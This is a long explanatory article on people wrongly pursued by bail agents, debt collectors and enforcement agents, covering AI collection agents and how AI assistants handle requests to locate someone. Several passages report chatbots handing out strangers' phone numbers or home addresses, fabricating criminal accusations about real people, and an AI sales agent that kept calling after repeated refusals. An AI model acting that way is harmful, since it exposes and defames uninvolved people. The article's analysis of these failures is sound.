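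The Associated Press (2015) reported that Farley denied pulling a gun and said the group wouldn't have gone if they had known whose house it was. That is a poor defence, since the agents needed to know whether the fugitive lived there, and a household without a police chief would have been just as innocent. A call to the Phoenix police beforehand, of the kind California requires, would probably have stopped them.

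Police said the agents were told numerous times that they had the wrong address and should leave, according to Reuters' *Bounty hunter arrested after mistaking Phoenix police chief for target* (2015). Criminal trespass usually requires the trespasser to know that he has no right to be there. An agent can plausibly deny knowing this when he first knocks, but less easily after the householder has told him several times.

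### How a debt reaches the wrong person

Debt collectors will mistakenly pursue far more people than bail agents will, because lenders dispose of bad debts in bulk. Bits about Money, a newsletter on financial infrastructure, describes two kinds of collection firm. Some collect for the lender, which still owns the debt, and others buy portfolios of old debts for a very small fraction of their face value.

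A 2013 study by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, found that large debt buyers paid an average of 4 cents per dollar of debt, or about $40 for a $1,000 debt. If getting the original application from the bank cost another $10 (an invented figure), the buyer's cost for that debt would rise by a quarter. Buyers mostly relied on a spreadsheet and received supporting documents for only a small share of accounts.

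Suppose María López stops paying a credit card in 2021. Her bank sells the debt in 2022, and the buyer gets one row of a spreadsheet with her name, Social Security number, last known address, balance and a few dates. It doesn't get any record of the phone call in which she told the bank she was moving. In 2024 the buyer resells the debt to another company, which pays for a skip trace after its letters come back undelivered.

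At this point the collector can reach the wrong person in three ways. The trace may return another María López, especially if the tracer searches by name and region. It may return the debtor's mother, who once shared an address with her. Or it may return the debtor's old mobile number, which now belongs to a stranger. Checking the Social Security number in the spreadsheet could catch the first two errors but not the third, because the phone number really was the debtor's.

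A person wrongly contacted about a debt can dispute it, but the next owner of the debt may not hear about the dispute. Federal rules bar a collector from selling a debt that it knows has been paid, settled or discharged in bankruptcy, but they have no similar ban for a debt that someone says belongs to another person. In the FTC's study, people disputed about 3% of the debts each year, and buyers said they had verified only about half of those. An unverified debt may still belong to the person contacted, so neither figure measures how often collectors pursued the wrong person.

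### What collectors may ask, and what they must say

The Fair Debt Collection Practices Act of 1977 treats a stranger in two different ways, depending on what the collector wants.

If the collector is only looking for the debtor, the stranger is a third party. The collector may ask for the debtor's home address, home telephone number and workplace, but may not reveal that the debtor owes money. It may generally contact each person only once, unless that person asks for another contact or the collector reasonably believes the first answer was wrong or incomplete. Thailand has a similar rule, and both rules exist partly to protect the debtor's privacy. Judging by complaints, collectors often break the US rule. In 56% of 2024 complaints about threats to contact someone or improper sharing of information, consumers reported that the collector had talked to a third party about the debt, according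 to the CFPB (2025).

If the collector demands payment from the stranger, the stranger has a debtor's rights, because the Act protects anyone "allegedly obligated" to pay, including a namesake who owes nothing. The collector must send a validation notice within five days of first contact, identifying the debt and explaining how to dispute it. If the stranger disputes the debt in writing within 30 days of receiving the notice, the collector must stop collecting until it sends verification.

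An obvious weakness of the notice is that it goes to an address. Under the current rules, a collector has not properly sent a notice if it learns that the notice came back undelivered. CFPB examiners found collectors who knew their notices had come back, then reached the person by phone and still gave no notice, which left the person with a demand for money and nothing in writing to dispute.

A collector may also verify a debt by sending only an account statement with the debtor's name on it, which doesn't prove that the María López it contacted is the one who owed the money. The person disputing the debt should therefore ask which identifiers the collector compared, and should give only enough information to show a mismatch, such as a year of birth. If they send a full Social Security number, the collector may add it to the debtor's file.

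### Old phone numbers

Mobile companies reissue disconnected numbers, so a debtor's old number usually ends up with someone else. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act (TCPA) requires consent before a company calls a mobile phone with an artificial or prerecorded voice, and the debtor's consent doesn't carry over to the number's new holder. Damages range from $500 to $1,500 per call.

Collectors can check whether a debtor's phone number may have passed to someone else by using a database of permanently disconnected numbers kept by the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone companies. A collector enters the number and the last date it knew the debtor had it, and the database shows whether the number has been disconnected since then. The result doesn't identify the new holder, and a "no" doesn't show that the debtor ever had the number. But a search costs little,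 and a collector that relied on a wrong "no" has a defence against TCPA claims.

A case from October 2026 shows that a collector's own records may not settle a dispute over its calls. A man sued United Collection Bureau over calls he said were prerecorded. The company produced evidence that it had used no prerecorded calls on his account, but he testified that the calls he received sounded identical. The judge left it to a jury to decide whom to believe, according to the National Law Review's *PRERECORDED PROBLEM* (2026). Saving voicemails and noting the time of each call can help the holder of a reassigned number in such a dispute.

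### Judgments that nobody answered

A collector who sues must have the court papers delivered to the defendant. A process server may hand them to another adult at the address or, in many states, leave them there and mail a copy. If the defendant has moved, a new tenant may throw the papers away. Some servers have dumped papers and then sworn that they delivered them, a fraud lawyers call "sewer service".

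If nobody answers a debt collection lawsuit by the deadline, usually 20 to 30 days, the court can enter a default judgment without checking whether the debt is real or the defendant is the right person. Pew, a research charity, reported in 2020 that more than 70% of debt collection lawsuits ended this way in the places that had data. Some of these defendants probably never saw the court papers, because a renter's address is often out of date within a few years.

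With a judgment, the collector can ask the court to order a bank to freeze an account or an employer to withhold wages. For ordinary debts, federal law caps the wage deduction at 25% of take-home pay. The bank typically freezes the money before telling the customer, so that a real debtor can't empty the account, and the customer may first learn of the lawsuit when a card is declined.

Debt collection can affect the wrong person in two ways. A collector may sue someone who owes nothing because a skip trace replaced the real debtor's details with theirs. Or a bank may search for the name on the order and find the account of a namesake who was never part of the lawsuit. The namesake's case is simpler to fix because the judgment doesn't apply to them, and the bank can confirm this from a Social Security number. The person who was sued has to go back to court and have the judgment set aside.

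About 11% of the 2024 complaints about legal threats and similar actions, or somewhat over 1,000, came from people who said they had been sued without proper notice. These must be a small fraction of the real total, since many lawsuits end in default and few people complain to a federal regulator about a state court case.

| Stage | What someone who doesn't owe the debt can do |
|---|---|
| A caller asks where somebody else is | Say that the number or address isn't that person's, and ask the company to record it. There is no duty to help find the debtor |
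| A caller demands payment | Ask for the company's name and a written notice. Don't pay anything "to clear it up", which may look like an admission |
| A validation notice arrives | Dispute the debt in writing within 30 days, say "this is not my debt", and keep proof of posting |
| The debt appears on a credit report | Dispute it with the credit bureau as well as the collector |
| A summons arrives | File an answer with the court by the deadline, even if the papers obviously concern someone else |
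| The bank freezes an account or an employer withholds pay | Get the court file, compare the address where papers were supposedly served with a lease from that date, and ask the court to set the judgment aside |
| A new collector writes about the same debt | Send copies of the earlier dispute and any reply |

The most common mistake people make is ignoring the summons, which is understandable when it names a different María López at an address where they have never lived. But the collector will tell the court that it served the defendant, and unless the recipient responds, nobody is likely to contradict it.

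Under the Fair Debt Collection Practices Act, a wronged person can sue the collector within a year for actual losses plus up to $1,000. The collector may escape liability if it shows that the mistake was unintentional and happened despite reasonable procedures to avoid it. Few people sue. In May 2026, consumers filed about 407 new lawsuits under the Act and 27,319 complaints with the CFPB, according to Collection Industry News' *Consumer Litigation Declined Across TCPA, FDCPA and FCRA* (2026).

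### Complaints about debts not owed

The CFPB received about 207,800 debt collection complaints in 2024. Attempts to collect a debt the person didn't owe were the most common subject, as they have been since the bureau began taking these complaints in 2013. That year's figures divide them by reason:

| Why the person said the debt wasn't owed | Share of these complaints |
|---|---|
| It was not their debt | 60% |
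| It came from identity theft | 28% |
| They had already paid | 10% |
| It had been discharged in bankruptcy | 3% |

The 60% is the closest thing to a national figure on wrong-person collection, but the category includes debts that people don't recognise and bills for things they never received, as well as debts that belong to someone else. People may not recognise a debt they owe because a company they have never heard of has bought it.

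The breakdown also omits some wrong-person cases, because the bureau analysed only complaints in which the company confirmed a commercial relationship with the person. If a company replies that the person is not its customer, the complaint is excluded, even though the company has admitted the clearest kind of mistake. The effect on the total is probably small, because companies gave administrative responses, for this or any other reason, to only about 2% of the complaints they received in 2024.

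Debt collection complaints rose 86% in 2025, to about 387,400. Complaints about debts not owed were more than double the monthly average of the previous two years, according to the CFPB's *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026). The report attributes much of the rise to people finding unfamiliar collections on their credit reports. They often guessed that the debts were someone else's or came from identity theft, but the report does not give separate figures for the two.

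The bureau says that credit repair companies, social media advice and AI agents that file complaints automatically have all increased the number of complaints, so the rise doesn't show that collectors pursued twice as many wrong people. The Government Accountability Office found the data reliable enough to describe trends, but couldn't check the bureau's explanation because the bureau declined to answer its questions, according to FedScoop's *CFPB dodges GAO questions about data reliability, complaint database* (2026). In 2026 the CFPB also stopped publishing the written accounts in complaints. Researchers had been able to use them to tell people who shared a debtor's name from victims of identity theft, two groups that the bureau's categories don't distinguish.

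FOX6's *Debt collection calls spiked in 2025* (2026) reported that more than 400,000 Americans had complained about debt collection in 2025, according to FTC data. Many of them are probably also counted in the CFPB's total, because the CFPB sends its complaints to the FTC's database.

Neither agency knows how many people collectors contacted, so nobody can calculate an error rate from the complaints. FICO's *Using AI to Improve Debt Collection and Recovery Strategies* puts the industry's own measure, "right-party contact", on calls at no more than 8–10% in most cases. That doesn't give an error rate either, because most of the other calls presumably reach voicemail or nobody, and FICO doesn't say how many reach a stranger.

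### AI agents that call and negotiate

Collectors are adopting AI quickly, but the usual headline figure is hard to interpret. *How AI Is Transforming Debt Collection* (2026), published by The Kaplan Group, a collection agency, cites a TransUnion survey in which use of AI or machine learning rose from 49% of firms in 2023 to 93% in 2025. The other 7% had no plans to adopt it, so the 93% may include firms that only plan to. It also covers software that only ranks accounts. More usefully, 64% of firms offered "virtual negotiators", which can arrange a payment plan without a human, up 35 percentage points in a year.

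Some companies leave the whole conversation to AI. Altur, a start-up whose voice and text agents collect debts for banks in Mexico, says on its Y Combinator page that it recovered more than $6 million in its first six months using only AI agents. It doesn't say how many people told the agents they had the wrong number.

The best public test of whether such an agent follows the rules comes from Thailand. *Following the Flow the Law Requires* (Pornpichitsuwan, Pachtrachai and Kraisingkorn, 2026) describes a calling agent that can only choose from a list of sentences the creditor has approved. A written procedure controls what the agent can do at each point in the call. For example, it can keep the account details locked until the person on the line has confirmed their name.

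The researchers tested the agent on 43 simulated calls under four procedures it had not seen. A small model that a company can run on its own computers passed 15 of the calls. After training on about 2,500 generated conversations, it passed 40. A model three times the size passed 37 without that training, so larger models may remove much of the difficulty.

Before training, the small model usually interpreted what the person said correctly but often failed to take the next step the procedure required. It closed only 22 of 43 calls under the correct outcome code, compared with 40 after training. A wrong code could matter a great deal to a stranger called by mistake, because if the agent records "refused to pay" instead of "wrong person", it or another agent will call again.

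The test is limited as a check against misidentification. In a typical procedure, software could check only 8 of the 35 rules. The other 27 were plain text that the model was supposed to follow. An audit found 11 defects in the procedures, and the tests could not have caught three of them because the same document supplied both the rules and the answers. An agent can also follow its procedure perfectly and still reach the wrong person. For example, someone with the same name will truthfully confirm it, so the agent also needs to ask for a detail such as a birth date.

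insideARM, a trade publication for collectors, advises firms to start with AI on inbound calls, where verification is easier and the agent is less likely to reach a third party. This is sensible advice. A person who rings about a letter usually has a reference number, while the agent that dials a skip-traced number knows only that somebody answered. A muddled call can also use up the one contact that the law allows with a third party.

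Collectors get no exemption for using AI. The National Law Review's *AI Robocalls, TCPA, and Texas Converge in Class Action* explains that the FCC treats an AI-generated voice as "artificial", so the TCPA's consent rule applies. But courts no longer have to follow the FCC's interpretation, according to Mondaq's *Car Dealer Chauffeured Into TCPA Wrong Number Case*. Both articles describe lawsuits over unwanted AI calls, though neither case involves a debt. In one, a woman alleges that an AI agent kept trying to sell her legal services after she had repeatedly answered "no". In the other, a man says an AI voice called his number about somebody else's car.

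No regulator is known to have brought a case over an AI agent collecting from the wrong person, and no published figure shows how often it happens. The lack of cases is weak evidence that mistakes are rare, because the CFPB has cut back its enforcement, though Mondaq reports that the FTC has kept bringing cases. The CFPB has also suggested raising the size threshold for supervising collectors. The highest threshold it suggested would remove about 95% of the firms now covered, although the remaining firms handle most of the market's revenue. Collectors could easily measure how often AI agents reach the wrong person, because each call already ends with an outcome code. They would need to count the "wrong person" codes, listen to a sample of the other calls and publish the results separately for AI and human callers.

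### Enforcement agents in England

In England, a mistake over an address can send enforcement agents, still widely known as bailiffs, to the wrong home to take goods. They collect court judgments, council tax arrears, parking penalties and criminal fines. Ordinary debt collectors cannot take goods, and a credit card company must win a county court judgment before it can send enforcement agents.

The main rules are in the Tribunals, Courts and Enforcement Act 2007 and regulations from 2013. The agent must give at least seven clear days' notice and may enter a home only if they reasonably believe the debtor usually lives there. For most debts, the agent can't force the door on a first visit, though criminal fines are an exception. The agent may take only goods that belong to the debtor.

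A tenant visited over a previous occupant's debt is well protected in law, because the debtor doesn't live there and owns nothing in the house. But the tenant may have returned the notice unopened because it was in the debtor's name, and the agent has heard many real debtors claim to be somebody else. In practice, the tenant has to show a tenancy agreement or council tax bill, which they can do through a window or by email to the firm. If the agent has already taken something, its owner can make a formal claim to get it back.

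English courts also enter most money judgments by default. A claimant can generally serve papers at the defendant's last known address, but must take reasonable steps to find the current address if there is reason to think the defendant has moved. When papers go to an old address, the first person to hear of the judgment may be whoever lives there now, as in the United States. A defendant who never received the papers can ask the court to set the judgment aside.

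The Enforcement Conduct Board, an independent body set up in 2022, oversees most private firms and can hear complaints from people at the wrong address as well as from debtors. There appears to be no national count of visits made over a previous occupant's debt. Firms could supply one, because their agents generally wear cameras and record the result of each visit.

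## How an AI assistant should handle a request to locate someone for enforcement

Anyone can tell a general-purpose AI assistant that they are a bail agent and ask where somebody lives. The assistant usually can't confirm that the requester has a right to look for that person. If it has only a name, it also can't tell which of several people with that name is the target.

### The namesake's claim

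Even if the requester could prove their authority, the assistant could still locate the wrong person. A warrant for James Miller doesn't entitle an officer to the address of a different James Miller, and a genuine badge doesn't help the assistant tell the two men apart. ICE officers had authority to look for Peter Davis Brown, but they asked a Florida jail to hold a different man, Peter Sean Brown.

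A requester can add details or complain about a refusal, and a target usually knows about the warrant or the debt. The namesake doesn't know that anyone is searching, so he can't point out that his birth date is different. The assistant is probably the only one who might say that it may have found the wrong man.

Namesakes are a bigger problem for an AI assistant than for a phone book. A phone book lists every James Miller, so the reader can see that there are 50 of them. An assistant that returns one address has picked one of them, and the requester may never learn that there were others.

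Asking the requester for more details makes the assistant less likely to expose a stranger, but it can also help a stalker find their target. A birth date, a middle name and a former address would help a bail agent avoid the wrong James Miller, but a violent former partner would know all three too. More questions therefore can't make up for not knowing who is asking.

### Ways to respond

The simplest policy is to refuse to give anyone a private address in an ordinary chat. The assistant then can't send a bail agent to the wrong house, and it doesn't have to guess who is honest. But the policy fails people with good reasons to ask, such as someone who has to serve court papers. And if the name is too common to search on, a refusal without an explanation doesn't tell the requester that.

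When the assistant refuses a request, it can also explain lawful channels, but not all of them screen the person asking. A court clerk or licensed investigator has rules to follow and a reason to ask questions. Many people-search websites sell to anyone who pays, so sending a refused requester to one of them defeats the purpose of the refusal.

It is more useful for the assistant to offer help checking records the requester already holds. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, allows a model to analyse sensitive text that the user pastes in, but not to add to it or infer missing parts. OpenAI reasons that someone who already has the text gains little from having it summarised or sorted. Models are also good at comparing records, and rarely confuse two people when given both records.

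OpenAI's reasoning is weaker for addresses, because a stalker with three possible addresses gains a great deal from learning which one is current. An assistant can reduce this risk by removing the addresses and comparing only names, birth dates and physical details. It can then report that two records describe different people without helping anyone work out which address is current.

Companies could also limit address searches to professional deployments whose customers they have verified. An agency can tie each search to an officer and a case number, and it has the birth dates and photographs that a consumer chatbot lacks. But even at a verified agency, an authorised officer can still look up a former partner or pick the wrong record.

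Finally, the assistant could give the address with its source, date and a statement of doubt. This is a sensible standard for professional use, where someone has a duty to read the doubts. In an ordinary chat, it does little to protect someone who only shares the target's name, because the requester now has their address. For example, a car dealership turned Sergio Ramirez away even though he was labelled only a "potential match".

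In an ordinary chat, the assistant should therefore not give out private addresses. It should explain why a name isn't enough to identify someone and offer to compare identifiers. It should search for people only in verified deployments, and should report the sources and dates of its results along with any doubts about them.

### Does refusing make things worse?

The main argument against refusing is that the requester will use a less careful tool instead. On some assumptions, this argument is right. Suppose 100 bail agents ask an assistant for an address, and its answers would send 20 of them to the wrong person. If it refuses, 20 agents give up and the other 80 use a website that is wrong 30% of the time. The website then sends 24 agents to the wrong person, four more than the assistant would have.

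Now suppose the assistant refuses but explains that the name fits dozens of people, and 40 of the 80 agents get the target's birth date from the court before they search elsewhere. If that cuts their error rate to 5%, those 40 reach two wrong people and the other 40 reach 12, for a total of 14. These figures are invented, but they illustrate how explaining a refusal can lead to fewer wrong identifications than answering or refusing without an explanation.

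An assistant's mistakes may also fall repeatedly on the same person, whereas careless investigators will probably guess differently and spread their errors across many people. If 40 requesters are looking for 40 different men called James Miller, an assistant that favours the one with the most web pages may send most of the requesters to him. Something like this happened to Fernando, the Spanish engineer whose mobile number chatbots gave to people looking for several different businesses.

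Speed adds to the problem, because a requester who gets an address in seconds hasn't taken time to find out how common the name is. An investigator who is guessing may also sound unsure on the phone, while a chatbot's guess looks the same as a fact.

An assistant is easier to correct than thousands of investigators, because a company can train its model to ask which James Miller the user is looking for, and that change applies to every later conversation.

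### What the companies' rules require

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXSI (formerly xAI, the maker of Grok) all restrict the use of private information, but only Anthropic and OpenAI have specific rules on law enforcement. The current version of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to companies' terms. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) followed on 20 November. The other two policies are Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) and SpaceXSI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026).

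| Company and date of the rules | Private information | Tracking | Law enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 12 November 2026 | No collecting "non-public contact details" without permission | No tracking people's location or movements without consent, even from data already collected | No use to "make or suggest decisions" to investigate, arrest or detain |
| OpenAI, 20 November 2026 | No distributing private information about people "without their authorization" | No monitoring or profiling of people through such information | Only with OpenAI's "review and approval" |
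| Google, 17 December 2024 | No use of personal data "without legally-required consent" | No tracking or monitoring people "without their consent" | No specific rule |
| SpaceXSI, 14 August 2026 | No violating a person's privacy | No "stalking, doxing, or phishing" | No specific rule |

Doxing means publishing or passing on someone's private details, usually to harm them. Each company allows some exceptions to its rules. Anthropic can agree to different terms with government customers if it judges the safeguards adequate, OpenAI approves particular partners case by case, and Google may allow a use if its public benefits outweigh its harms. SpaceXSI's narrower exception lets people test its safeguards with its written consent.

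These rules are harder to apply to private requesters. Anthropic's ban covers "criminal justice processes", which probably include a bail agent's search for a defendant who missed court. It is less clear whether OpenAI would count this search as law enforcement, but its privacy rule would cover a request for the defendant's home address either way. Anthropic bans "abusive debt collection", so ordinary collection is presumably allowed, but a collector still can't use Anthropic's models to gather non-public contact details without permission.

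Gizmodo's *Anthropic Wants to Be the One Good AI Company in Trump's America* cites a Semafor report that law enforcement agencies felt stifled by Anthropic's limits on police work. In August 2025 Anthropic rewrote this part of its policy and said the new wording did not change what it allowed. If other companies accept the work, Anthropic's ban moves it to them, which is the argument against refusing.

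None of the four policies addresses the risk of confusing two people with the same name. They protect privacy, and they help a stranger called James Miller only because an assistant that withholds an address can't give out the wrong one. In its Model Spec, OpenAI comes closest to a rule about accuracy by asking models to cite sources for personal data where possible. It also tells them to refuse requests for private information "even if the information is available somewhere online". Those passages date from October 2025. OpenAI revised the document on 18 August 2026, and the changes listed in its *Model Release Notes* (2026) don't mention privacy.

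### What chatbots have done in tests

Only testing can show whether a model follows its company's written rules. OpenAI's rule against giving out private details was already in force when ChatGPT gave the journalist Matt Novak another Matt Novak's phone number in May 2026. SpaceXSI's current policy is newer than the December 2025 test in which Grok gave out home addresses, so that test can't show whether Grok follows the policy.

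In a small test in January 2026, Justin Sherman, a scholar at the privacy group EPIC, asked Gemini, ChatGPT, Claude and Meta AI whether they could provide "someone's home address" (Sherman 2026, *Dear Chatbots*). All four refused. This is weak evidence that they would protect a particular person, because he hadn't named anyone and they had no address to give. The companies have since released newer models.

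Sherman then asked Gemini and ChatGPT where else he could find a home address. Gemini named several people-search websites. ChatGPT described such sites in general terms and warned that they are often outdated or inaccurate, then listed ten by name when he asked. It also suggested courts, lawyers and licensed investigators.

Sherman worries that these instructions could help a stalker. They could also harm someone with the same name as the person sought, because a bail agent who follows them with only a name will see listings for several people. ChatGPT's warning about inaccurate data was useful, but neither answer included a first step of establishing which person he was looking for.

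Outsiders also have difficulty learning how companies enforce their rules. Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) reported that only three of ten leading developers disclosed how they enforced their policies, and only two gave users any justification when they did. Those figures come from a 2023 survey, and some companies now publish more. Anthropic, for example, lists warnings, limits and suspension among its penalties.

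### A bail agent with a name and a city

Suppose a man tells a consumer chatbot that he is a licensed bail agent. He says that James Miller has missed a court date and lives in Columbus, Ohio, and asks for Miller's address.

A poor answer would give the street address of a 52-year-old James Miller, add that he "appears to be" the defendant, and offer directions. The chatbot would have found several men with that name and chosen the one with the most search results, with no reason to think that the defendant was 52.

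If, for example, the city has 500,000 adults and one in 10,000 is a man named James Miller, about 50 men there have that name. If the defendant is one of them, an arbitrary choice has a 2% chance of being right. If there is an even chance that he has left the city, that chance falls to about 1%. Even if the address is current, the agent would almost certainly be at the wrong man's house.

A better answer might read:

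> I can't give out a home address. A name and a city also aren't enough to identify him, because there are probably dozens of James Millers in Columbus and nearly all of them have nothing to do with your case. The court file should have the defendant's full name, date of birth and case number, and the clerk can tell you whether the warrant is still open. The bail company's application should have his photograph, the address he gave and the co-signer's name. If you have two records and aren't sure they're for the same man, you can send me the names, birth dates and descriptions without the addresses, and I'll list what matches and what doesn't.

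This answer hardly hinders a genuine agent, because the company that wrote the bond (the surety) should already have most of what he needs. Someone posing as an agent leaves without an address. The answer also doesn't accuse the person asking of anything, which matters because most people who ask may well be honest.

The agent might reply with a photograph of his licence and the defendant's birth date. The birth date would help a great deal in identifying the defendant, since the chance that any of the other 50 men shares it is only about 1 in 400. But the chatbot can't authenticate the photograph, and even a real licence wouldn't show that this defendant is the agent's client. The chatbot should still withhold the address, but it can help the agent compare the birth date with the records he holds.

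### The same search at a sheriff's office

Suppose the request comes from a sheriff's warrant unit, through a system the office bought for this purpose. The officer has logged in under her own name and entered the warrant number. The software provider has approved the use, and the system can read the court file and the state's licence records.

The system can now search, but it has to show its evidence. For an invented James Miller, the output might look like this:

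| Part of the output | Entry |
|---|---|
| Target, from the court file | James Robert Miller, born 14 March 1988, with a booking photograph and fingerprints |
| Candidate | James R. Miller, from the state's driving licence records |
| Identifiers that match | First and last name, middle initial, full date of birth |
| Identifiers that don't match | Height is 5 feet 8 on booking and 6 feet 1 on the licence |
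| Identifiers not compared | Photograph, fingerprints |
| Source and date of the address | The licence holder gave it on 2 June 2023, and no later record confirms it |
| Conflicts | Another household's lease at the address began in February 2026 |
| Custody | No match in county or state records, searched today |
| Identity | Not established |
| Current address | Not established |
| Next step | Compare the licence and booking photographs |

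The table shows the officer the five-inch difference in height and the newer lease, either of which is a reason not to go to the house yet. Listing the identifiers nobody compared also stops her from assuming the photographs matched. A system that reduced all this to one score might report a strong match, because the name and full birth date agree.

The system must be able to answer "not established". If it has to return an address for every target, it will return somebody else's whenever the target isn't in its records. Suppose that for 100 targets, a system that must always answer gives 65 correct addresses and 35 wrong ones, while a system that can decline gives 62 correct and 6 wrong, and declines the other 32. The second system loses three correct addresses but avoids 29 wrong ones. By the same reasoning as the threshold formula, that is worthwhile if a wrong address does more than about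 a tenth as much harm as a correct one does good.

If supervisors treat a result of "not established" as a failed search, officers will press the system for its best guess. The agency should therefore record "not established" as a completed search.

Anthropic's standard terms forbid tracking people through data already collected. They would probably rule out this deployment, so the sheriff would need a tailored contract. OpenAI would have to approve the deployment and would require human review of any high-stakes action.

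### Who answers for a wrong address

If the bail agent forces his way into the wrong James Miller's house, Miller's clearest claim is against the agent, who chose to act and could have checked the birth date. Terms of service also place responsibility on the user. SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026), dated 27 October, make users responsible for checking Grok's output and require them to cover the company's costs if someone sues over their use of it. Google's *Learn about responses from Gemini Apps* warns users that Gemini may give inaccurate answers about people and tells them to double-check.

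These terms don't bind Miller, who never agreed to them. He can still try to sue the provider, but recent rulings suggest he would have a hard time in the United States.

In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a journalist asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit, and its answer included a made-up accusation that Mark Walters, a radio host, had embezzled money. In May 2025 a Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI, partly because the company had warned that ChatGPT makes mistakes and the journalist had soon established that the claim was false. Walters also hadn't shown that OpenAI was at fault or that he had suffered any loss.

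Miller's defamation case would be stronger in some ways, because the agent believed the answer and acted on it, and Miller is a private person whose door was broken. But defamation requires a false statement, and it is true that James Miller lives at this address. The false part is the suggestion that he is the man who missed court. A chatbot that repeats the accusation next to his address comes much closer to defaming him than one that gives only the address.

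German courts may be less forgiving. In September 2025 the Hamburg Regional Court issued a preliminary injunction against xAI after Grok falsely claimed on X that the campaign group Campact received taxpayers' money. The court treated the statement as the company's own. An injunction can stop a company from repeating a falsehood, but it comes too late for someone whom enforcement officers or debt collectors have already visited.

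A negligence claim may fit a wrong address better than a defamation claim. In *Remsburg v. Docusearch* (2003), an information broker had sold a woman's workplace address to a man who then killed her. The New Hampshire Supreme Court held that a company selling such information must take reasonable care not to expose the person to foreseeable harm. Miller could argue that an AI provider owes a similar duty to people whose addresses it gives out, and that confusing namesakes is foreseeable. The provider would reply that it didn't sell anyone information about him as a target, and that the agent's break-in was the real cause. Neither argument is obviously right, and the New Hampshire ruling doesn't bind other states.

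The organisation that deploys a model can be separately at fault. If a sheriff's office buys software that hides dates and mismatches, its officers will make mistakes that neither they nor the model's provider could easily prevent. It would be fair to hold the requester responsible for acting without a check, the deployer for making checks difficult, and the provider for giving strangers' addresses to unverified users. The law doesn't divide responsibility this neatly, and police have defences that bail agents lack.

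### The right to a correction

European data-protection law gives people a right to have inaccurate personal data corrected, and a company normally has a month to respond. The right covers people who have never used its product, which matters because Anthropic, like other developers, obtains personal data from third parties to train its models, according to its *Privacy Policy*.

A language model is hard to correct because it has no entry for James Miller that an employee can edit. In March 2025 the privacy group noyb complained to Norway's data-protection authority on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen, whom ChatGPT had falsely told that he had murdered two of his sons. The story included real details, such as his home town. By then OpenAI had connected ChatGPT to web search, and the chatbot no longer repeated the story. But noyb argued that the false information might still be in the model and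 that a disclaimer doesn't satisfy the duty to keep data accurate.

Companies can block a chatbot from writing a particular name. In 2024, users found that ChatGPT stopped mid-response when it was about to write certain names, including that of Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue over a false claim. Such a block affects everyone with the name, so blocking "James Miller" would prevent the chatbot from discussing thousands of people by name.

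The namesake has a further difficulty because his address may be correct. The error is the link between him and someone else's warrant, and that link may have existed only in one conversation he has never seen. He could ask the company to erase his address or stop using it, which would help more than a correction. If the assistant found the address through a web search, he would also have to contact the site that published it.

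Americans have no general federal right to correct the information a private company holds about them. California gives its residents that right, but the right doesn't cover most publicly available information, which may include a person's address.

A verified deployment can offer a better remedy because it keeps a log. After a mistaken visit, the sheriff's office can find the search, see which record the officer relied on, and add the kind of note that might have spared David Sosa a second arrest.
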